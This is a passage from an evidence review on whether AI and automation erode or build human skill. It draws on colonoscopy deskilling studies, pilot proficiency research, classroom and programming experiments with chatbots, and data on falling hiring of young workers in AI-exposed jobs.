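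Many employers in the valve industry responded by training their workers. About half the plants offered technical training by 1997, and another 21 percent introduced it over the next five years. Plants that bought new computer-controlled tools were more likely to introduce training. The training seems to have worked, because plants that introduced it reduced their setup times by roughly 40 percent more than comparable plants that did not.

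Even so, about 30 percent of plants had no technical training program in 2002. Most required only a high school diploma from their machine operators, and just 5 percent required an apprenticeship. Operators at plants without a program had to learn the new skills informally or bring them from a previous job.

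## Do experienced workers lose skills they stop using?

Most studies of automated workplaces, including those of the valve plants, did not test what workers could still do without the machine. Yet every view of hollowing out assumes that people get worse at what they stop practicing. It therefore matters how quickly people who were good at a task get worse, and how much practice they need to stay good at it.

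### How people forget

In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of unused skills. According to Gan and Gan's summary of that work, skills decline without use, and mental skills and skills that demand accuracy decline faster than physical ones. Vlasblom and colleagues' 2020 review of safety-critical professions found that retention also depends on initial training, refresher practice and task complexity.

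A likely reason for the difference is that people doing physical tasks often get cues as they go. A driver who turns the wheel too far sees the car drift and corrects it. Someone working through a mental procedure has to remember each step, and may get no signal after forgetting one.

Experienced workers can forget even routine skills after years without using them. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

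But automation often takes away only part of a person's practice, and only some of the time. Colonoscopy is the best-studied example. A doctor passes a flexible camera through the patient's colon to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can draw a box around anything suspicious in the video. This helps the doctor search, but the doctor still steers the camera.

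### Polish doctors on days without AI

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared the rate in the three months before AI was introduced with the rate on AI-free days in the three months afterward.

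The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 percent. Afterward, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 procedures done without AI, or 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop, the range reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

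Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more people from their waiting lists. The new patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of adenomas, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for sex and for whether a patient was over 60 hardly changed the result. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and could not adjust for differences they had not recorded.

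The centers also got busier, performing 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Rosenbluth, in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, points out that the doctors may have paid less attention to each patient. Doctors inspect the colon while withdrawing the camera, so the time they spent doing this would be one way to check. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, notes that this information is missing and could matter a great deal.

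The results from the days with AI strengthen these doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures on those days, which was also lower than before the system arrived. An earlier randomized trial found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, so the rate with AI should have been about 34 percent if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed. Something seems to have lowered detection on both kinds of day, such as a different mix of patients or a rushed schedule. Lost skill could also have done this, because the AI can only flag what the doctor brings into view, but the AI should have made up for some of the loss.

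### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the AI caused the whole drop, forgetting is a poor explanation for it, because the doctors still got plenty of practice. They performed 648 procedures without the AI in the second period, only 18 percent fewer than in the first. The true reduction was probably smaller, since the study left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the AI arrived.

In the simple equation for a stock of skill, 18 percent less practice eventually lowers skill by 18 percent. If people forget 10 percent of their skill a year, the loss after three months is less than half a percent. The Polish detection rate fell 21 percent from its earlier level, far more than the equation predicts, although the comparison is rough because a detection rate doesn't directly measure skill.

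Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different mechanism, in which doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who has learned to wait for AI to mark possible polyps may search less thoroughly when it is off.

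That would still be a fall in unaided performance, and a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient even if the doctor had the skill to find it. But it would not be skill erosion, and the remedy would be different. A doctor who has stopped searching carefully may only need feedback on their detection rate, while one who can no longer recognize an adenoma needs training.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favorably in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, calling it "skill reallocation." If AI handles much of the spotting, doctors may pay more attention to exposing the whole lining of the colon or deciding which growths matter.

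If doctors had shifted their attention to the most dangerous growths, they should have found at least as many of them as before. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a fall of about half. The study therefore provides little evidence for or against such a shift.

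The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 percent to 22.4 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance. People who do unusually well in one period, partly through luck, tend to do less well in the next. This may explain why the women's rate fell further, but not why the overall average fell.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their own work "hypothesis-generating." Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, similarly classifies it as a "signal," meaning a finding from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations open.

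### No clear change in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The six doctors who had already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies are the best comparison with the Polish group.

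| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| When the second measurement took place | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
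| Detection before | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection after | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.70 (0.55–0.90) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a detection afterward with the odds before, so 1 means no change. The Norwegian interval includes 1, but also a fall in detection from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent. A fall of 3 percentage points would fit both studies. The Norwegian study is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a smaller loss.

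The Norwegian measure could also miss the kind of loss found in Poland. It excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the easiest to overlook. If the Polish doctors mostly missed tiny adenomas, the same decline in Norway would barely have shown up. But larger growths are more likely to become dangerous, so the Norwegian result is reassuring about the misses that matter most.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the effect of AI is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If performance recovers soon after doctors stop using AI, the decline would look more like a change in attention than like forgetting. But the Norwegian figure is an average over about 174 unaided procedures per doctor, so a doctor could have started the last phase badly and recovered during it.

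It is also unclear how much the experienced Norwegian doctors relied on the AI. Their detection rate while using it was 26.7 percent, slightly lower than before. Some doctors found the system's sound signal disturbing. A doctor who ignores the machine and searches as carefully as ever is still practicing, so there is no reason to expect a loss of skill.

The seven less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent after they lost access to it. But they were gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

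### What other hospitals have found

A longer study from Japan also found no decline in doctors' detection of adenomas without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one center for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 procedures with AI and 2,356 without, matched for similar patients. Doctors who had been finding adenomas in at least a quarter of their procedures improved.

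An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that it came from a single center and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. Doctors may also have improved with experience over the three years, so a steady rate could still include some loss of skill from AI.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter, reports that in the Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in procedures without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths, but the two groups of patients may also have differed despite the matching. If AI does distract doctors, it harms their work while they are using it, which is a separate problem from losing skill.

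The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), reports on US veterans' hospitals that received AI in a randomly chosen order. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 without it. The study did not measure unaided performance after exposure to AI, but the fall at facilities without AI shows why a comparison group matters, since detection can change for reasons unrelated to AI. The Polish and Norwegian studies had no group of doctors who never used AI.

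### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In simulator research that Gan and Gan cite, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the mental skills needed to fly by hand. These include tracking the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. Arthur and colleagues found the same pattern across many kinds of task.

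Pilots' manual flying skills can fade too. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that how well they handled the aircraft was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand, following a narrow path down to the runway. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

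A veteran who seldom flies by hand may therefore do worse than a less experienced pilot who does it often. This fits the idea that skills need regular practice to maintain. But these studies compared different pilots and did not follow the same pilots as they practiced less. Pilots who enjoy flying by hand may both do it more and be better at it. Pilots on long routes also make fewer landings than those on short routes, and the two groups may differ in age or aircraft type.

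In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. It said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a joint government and industry working group also recommended that pilots get opportunities to practice.

A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA also could not easily find out how often pilots flew by hand. Three years after giving its advice, it therefore could not tell whether airlines were following the advice or whether it worked.

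### Why safer flights don't settle the question

Fatal accidents have become much rarer per flight over the decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. This may seem odd if pilots have lost an important skill.

But the accident rate measures pilots and machines together, not pilots' unaided performance. Suppose that without automation, pilots make a fatal error on one flight in a million. With automation, they have to take over on one flight in 100,000, and they fail in one of every 100 of those emergencies. That produces one fatal accident in 10 million flights. If lack of practice doubles their failure rate, there is one fatal accident in 5 million flights. Flying is still five times safer than without automation, but half of the accidents would not have happened if pilots had kept their skill.

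These numbers are invented, but they show that the accident rate can fall even when pilots' skills seriously decline. They also show why an airline would be wrong to give up automation to preserve skill. The better comparison is between automation with extra practice and automation without it. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control have also made flying safer, so we can't tell from the falling accident rate how much automation has contributed.

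Similarly, an AI system for colonoscopy could reduce the number of missed adenomas overall while making doctors worse at finding them without it. In the Polish study, though, detection was lower than before, even with the AI on, so the study does not show an overall benefit.

### Rules that require practice

Some regulators require workers to keep practicing. Under US rules, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft within the previous 90 days to fly it. Nuclear regulators require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts, complete yearly exercises and take an annual operating test.

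Evidence that these rules preserve skill is mostly indirect. The studies of pilots suggest that recent practice helps, but they do not show that three landings in 90 days is enough. Landing also exercises only part of what a pilot needs. If Casner and colleagues are right, the mental skills of manual flight fade first. Those skills may get little practice, because a pilot can meet the landing requirement after letting the autopilot fly nearly all of the route.

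The shift requirement for reactor operators has a similar weakness. An operator may spend most of a shift watching a plant that runs normally, and Bainbridge argued that watching does not maintain the skill needed to take control. The annual exercises and tests are more promising because they involve the rare events that require the skill. Studies of medical education cited by Gan and Gan found that simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. This supports the use of simulators, although a method that teaches a skill well may not maintain it as well.

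Gan and Gan propose that organizations that rely on people to check work adopt all three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test without the machine, and supervision for anyone returning after too little practice. They would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, rather than on hours. Testing also reveals skill loss that the required practice failed to prevent, which counting hours or landings cannot do.

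Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors, including scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish result is a reason for caution about scheduled practice. Those doctors already worked without AI in almost half of their procedures, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall by changing how carefully they searched, more time without it may not help unless they also get feedback on what they miss. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now."

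### An experiment that could settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which participants switch between two conditions in random order. The veterans' hospitals show that the kind of random rollout Gan and Gan propose is possible on a large scale. To measure skill, the hospitals with AI would also have to turn it off on randomly chosen days. Researchers could then compare unaided detection at those hospitals with detection in the same months at hospitals still waiting for the system. A change in patients or a busy winter would affect both groups.

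The trial would have to be much larger than the Polish and Norwegian studies. To reliably detect a fall from 28.4 to 25.4 percent, it would need about 3,400 unaided procedures in each group, and more if doctors at the same hospital tend to perform alike. The veterans' study recorded more than 35,000 procedures at the hospitals with AI after it was introduced, so a trial of this size is feasible.

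Detection rates alone would not distinguish lost skill from less effort. Researchers could also test the doctors on recorded colonoscopies containing adenomas that other experts had already identified, and tell them their answers would be scored. Doctors who find these adenomas but miss similar ones at work can still recognize them and have probably stopped searching as carefully. Those who used to pass the test and now fail it have lost some of their ability. Removing the AI from some hospitals and repeating the test every month would show how long they take to regain it.

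The same trial could show how much practice is enough. Researchers could randomly assign some doctors to work without AI one day a week and others one day a month, and test both groups for several years. Regulators could then base a minimum on the amount of practice that preserved the skill.

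## Do people learn from work that a machine largely does?

Most of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find adenomas before they used AI. People who start a job today may work with a machine from the first day, as surgical residents do with the robot. Whether they learn the skill depends on how much they pick up from work the machine helps them do.

### Good work is not evidence of learning

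Employers and teachers usually see only the finished work. If a machine helped produce it, the quality depends on the machine as well as the person. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 percent of a set of math problems correctly. A pupil who copies every answer scores 70 percent and may have learned nothing, while a pupil who works alone and gets half of them right scores 50. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Lenharo that people can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing those skills themselves.

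Many workplace studies measure only this borrowed performance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports an experiment in which some customer-service staff at the online retailer Alibaba were randomly assigned an AI assistant. Those with the assistant identified customers' problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings. But these results would look the same whether the staff were learning the job or just passing on the assistant's replies.

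To find out whether people have learned, researchers have to test them without the machine and compare their results with those of people who never had it, since beginners improve with experience anyway.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study in which Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants without a technical background. The consultants could do data-science tasks with the AI but not after they lost it, and the researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton." The consultants had apparently learned little, though that does not mean they had become worse at anything they could do before.

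### Pupils who asked for the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a math topic, the pupils practiced problems, and then they took an exam without books, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practiced.

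The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. One group had just their notes and textbook. A second had an open chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third had a guided tutor that ran on the same model. Teachers gave this tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and its instructions were to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
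|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Guided tutor | 65 | 32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent but lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127 percent, but its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had only a textbook. The exam loss from the open chatbot could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 30 percent, and the tutor's effect could be anywhere from a 9 percent loss to a 7 percent gain.

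The open chatbot solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, so it may have misled some pupils. Bastani and colleagues therefore compared problems it usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. Its mistakes greatly reduced practice scores but had a much smaller and less certain effect on exam scores. The estimates imply that about two-thirds of the exam loss would have remained if the chatbot had never made mistakes, but they are too imprecise to rule out that the loss would have disappeared.

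The researchers think the main problem was that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch." Their most common message was "What is the answer?" If this is right, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and could make copying more tempting.

Pupils' practice scores counted toward their final grades, so they had a good reason to copy. A correct answer helped them even if they didn't understand it. A worker with a daily quota of tasks is in a similar position.

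The pupils also misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam. People who do not notice that they are learning less are unlikely to change how they work.

### Programmers who made fewer mistakes

Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. None had used Trio before, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

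The programmers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had not. All of the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 others ran out of time. But the AI users were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap appeared at every level of experience, from programmers with one or two years to those with more than seven. Experienced workers can therefore miss out on learning too, because they are beginners again whenever they have to learn a new tool.

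The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone checking a machine's code needs. One likely reason is that programmers who worked without AI had more errors of their own to fix, typically three, compared with one for those who used AI. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which the programmers had to correct before their code would run.

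Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
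| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, close to the 67 percent average of the programmers without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. However, the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. If the more able programmers tended to ask for explanations, they would probably have scored above 67 percent without AI, so even they may have learned less than they could have.

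Extra effort did not help if it involved no thinking. Some people retyped the assistant's code instead of pasting it, which took longer, but they did no better on the quiz.

The experiment took about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their job. Shen and Tamkin had told them to work as fast as they could. At work, some programmers might study the code later, while others might never look at it again. Newer AI agents can write and test a program with much less human involvement than a chat assistant requires. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from working with these agents, but they did not test this.

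In an early trial run, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin eventually switched to a recruitment platform where they could check screen recordings. An employer who wants to know what staff can do unaided may need to supervise the test just as closely.

### Support agents when the software failed

Customer-support agents seem to have learned from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. About 1,600 of them got an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore.

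This tool is old by AI standards. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and most of the agents given the tool got it in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

With the tool, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more. New agents who had the tool from the start resolved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

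All of these gains came while the tool was running, so it could have produced them without the agents learning anything. But the tool sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, and during these outages the agents' chats were still 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the tool. Agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster during an outage, but those who had used it for three months were, as one would expect if the agents were gradually learning.

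The outages are weaker evidence than an exam would be. They were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long each chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. Agents also saved more time during outages than the 10 to 15 percent they saved when the tool was working, which would be strange if the tool still gave them any help beyond what they had already learned. The chats during outages may have been easier.

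Agents who had followed many of the tool's suggestions in their first month worked faster during later outages, while those who had ignored most of them did not. This link between reliance and learning is surprising, because the pupils and programmers who relied most on AI seem to have learned the least.

The nature of the job may explain this. An agent who sent a suggested reply soon saw how the customer reacted. Because 16 topics accounted for more than 90 percent of chats, the same kinds of problems kept coming back, and the agent could try a successful approach again. Agents also kept practicing without the tool, since even when it was working, it offered no suggestions in 30 to 40 percent of chats.

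The suggestions were probably worth learning from, too. The tool's developers trained it on past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, who tended to ask more questions before proposing a solution. Managers could review only a small fraction of an agent's chats and often pointed out poor results without explaining how to improve them.

Ide's basic model assumes that people gain tacit knowledge only by working beside an expert. In this case, software seems to have passed on some of that knowledge as a by-product of answering customers. The most skilled agents had less to learn. Their productivity barely changed, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

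### Go players and a stronger machine

Machines have long played chess and Go better than people do, but people have kept playing both games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a program that plays better than any human to estimate each player's chance of winning after the actual move, and compared it with the chance after the moves the program would have made. Professionals made significantly better moves once such programs existed. They also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

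Some of this improvement could come from memorization. A professional can study the openings a program plays most often and repeat them in a tournament, much as chess players use computers to prepare long sequences of opening moves. The increase in new moves suggests that players were doing more than copying one another, but a move that is new to human games can still come from a program. Positions later in a game are a better test of new thinking, because by then the players have usually reached a position that neither has studied and have to work out the next move themselves.

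The Go results come from professionals with years of training, so they do not show that weaker players improved as well. A beginner might see which move a program ranks highest without understanding why.

Practice survived in these games because nobody saves money by having a machine play instead of a person. Spectators want to see what people can do, and tournament rules forbid players from consulting a program during a game, so every tournament game tests unaided performance. Players also have to choose a move before they find out what a program would have done.

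A law firm's clients, by contrast, want a sound contract and may not care who drafts it. If a machine can do the drafting, the firm saves money by letting it, and its lawyers lose the practice. Go players kept practicing and gained a better way to study, so their experience shows that people can learn from a machine that outperforms them, but not that they will learn when it takes over their work.

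### Newer and longer experiments

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a review of research on generative AI in education for Stanford University. They collected 1,686 papers but found only 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect. These studies suggest that students are more likely to learn when they use AI to understand new material than when they have it produce their work, though neither use helped consistently.

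Less selective reviews are much more positive. The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* describes 39 meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, that all reported substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill of Ivy Tech Community College examined 14 of them and found serious flaws. One underlying study gave nursing students three hours of study a week with an instructor who used AI and compared them to students who had no study sessions, so the first group would probably have done better with any instructor.

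Some of the best evidence of harm outside an experiment comes from an American online math platform. In a 2026 study that Walker and colleagues include, Rismanchian and colleagues compared text problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when practicing unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 70 percent of the text problems right would now get about 64 percent.

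The study covers 3.2 million answers and other interactions, and many other possible causes, such as disrupted schooling, should have affected both kinds of problem. But the researchers inferred chatbot use from changes in how long students spent on each kind of problem, so they could not compare individual users with nonusers.

Barcaui (2025), also in the review, tested students after a longer delay than most studies did. Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with either ChatGPT or traditional resources. The ChatGPT users spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Since they spent less time on the subject, they may still have learned just as much per hour. If so, they could have avoided the loss by spending the time they saved on further study.

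AI can also improve learning. According to Walker and colleagues, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Those who used AI knew more than the others immediately afterward and a week later. The gains lasted better for students who used AI mainly for explanations than for those who used it mainly to draft the essay.

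In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Their pupils' math scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to those of pupils who had ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 60 percent of the comparison group. Google helped run the experiment. The pupils also worked in pairs, toward goals set by their teachers, and discussed the work as a class, so the AI may not account for all of the gain.

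Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor that offered hints and explanations on a math platform, in an experiment with almost 7,000 pupils in 20 American schools. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer problems than those without it, and they did no better on a later test. Even a tutor that explains things can take up time that people would otherwise spend practicing.

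Nearly all of these studies tested students, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether any gains last beyond the short term. There is even less evidence about working adults. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals working with AI. Experts more often broke a task into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its output critically. Novices more often handed over the task, pasted in the result and checked it only superficially. If this holds more widely, novices tend to use AI in the way that teaches them least, even though they have the most to learn.

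### What separates the gains from the losses

Go players have to attempt a problem themselves before the machine helps, and so did the programmers who asked only about concepts. This is a plausible rule, but experiments that Walker and colleagues review give it only mixed support. Singh and colleagues (2026) asked graduate students to write hints for fixing faulty code. Those who had to submit their own hint before seeing the AI's wrote better hints, but they did not learn significantly more than students who could get the AI's help immediately.

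In a German experiment by Fischer and colleagues (2025), students who could use a chatbot from the start of a 25-minute session outperformed students who had to wait ten minutes for it. A person who knows too little to start may gain nothing from struggling alone.

Withholding the answer does not always help people learn. Bastani's guided tutor gave only hints, and its users did better on the exam than users of the open chatbot. But Cao and colleagues (2026) found that, among 199 American college students, those who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those who had to work through hints first.

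The explanation may matter more than the delay. In another experiment in the review, by Blasco and Charisi (2025), high school students did better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. But people have to read an explanation to learn from it, and many of the pupils in Turkey asked the open chatbot only for the answer when they could have asked it to explain its solutions.

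Quick feedback is another likely reason the support agents succeeded. In *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that they learned by adapting a suggestion, seeing how the customer reacted and then handling the next case, while a student who copies a solution skips the practice. Tsipursky presents this as a hypothesis because none of the studies randomly varied the feedback people received.

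Feedback seems to teach people when they have to use it themselves, and getting it quickly is not enough. The programmers who kept asking AI to check or fix their code also got quick feedback, but they had the lowest quiz scores. When their code failed, the assistant worked out why, so they did not have to. The support agents, by contrast, had to interpret the customer's reaction and choose what to say next.

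This kind of learning takes time, which employers may not want to pay for. Ma and colleagues found that working in ways that preserved understanding tended to reduce how much of the task people completed. But in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes, just two and a half minutes longer than those who had AI write everything, and scored 65 percent on the quiz instead of 39 percent. Many employers might accept that much extra time for the better understanding.

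But as machines get faster, employers give up more time when they let people do the work themselves to learn. Suppose a newer AI agent could finish the same two tasks in two minutes. A programmer who still took 22 minutes would learn as much as before, but the employer would give up 20 minutes for that learning instead of two and a half.

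## Are fewer beginners being hired and trained?

If employers stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain the experience needed to verify AI's work, however well AI tools teach those who have jobs. Employment of young people has fallen in the American jobs most exposed to AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI caused and whether the decline will last.

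### Falling numbers in exposed jobs

The most recent figures come from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed group of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI. Software developers and customer-service representatives are in the most exposed group, while home health aides are among the least exposed.

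Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. The gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

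Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly handed tasks to AI rather than working on them with it. The usage data is published by the AI company Anthropic and covers its Claude models.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that cover industries and states instead of occupations. In the fifth of industry-state groups most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries.

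By early 2025, the hiring rate for young workers in the exposed industries had largely recovered, but only because those industries employed fewer young people. For example, an industry with 100 young workers that hires 40 a year has a hiring rate of 40 percent. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 35 a year, the rate is again about 40 percent, but it hires five fewer young people each year.

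*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares employment at firms that adopted generative AI with employment at other firms. It uses almost 200 million job ads to identify adopters, which it defines as firms that advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations, and tracks employment through the online résumés of about 65 million workers. Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters, while senior employment continued on its earlier path. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' ads for junior jobs, but not in their ads for senior ones.

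*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used records of Sweden's whole workforce to compare jobs within the same employer. By early 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 5.5 percent in the most exposed jobs relative to the others, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 percent.

All four teams traced the fall mainly to slower hiring. Lodefalk and colleagues explain in ProMarket that in Sweden, the number of young people leaving exposed jobs changed only about a quarter as much as hiring did. The immediate danger is therefore that beginners miss the chance to learn skills, rather than that workers lose skills they already have.

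Using a similar method, Kauhanen and Rouvinen found no comparable fall in Finland. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of actual AI use to employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

### Interest rates, education and timing

Higher interest rates discourage hiring of all kinds, and central banks raised rates sharply in 2022. Sweden's central bank began in April, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so Lodefalk and colleagues could measure how job ads changed after each event. Using 4.6 million ads, they found that ads for the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 12 percent relative to others after the rate increase. The further fall after ChatGPT's release was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

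Interest rates may therefore explain much of the overall fall in job ads, but they do not easily explain why young people's employment fell relative to that of older colleagues at the same employer. Tucker estimates that interest rate changes account for at most a quarter of this relative fall in the United States.

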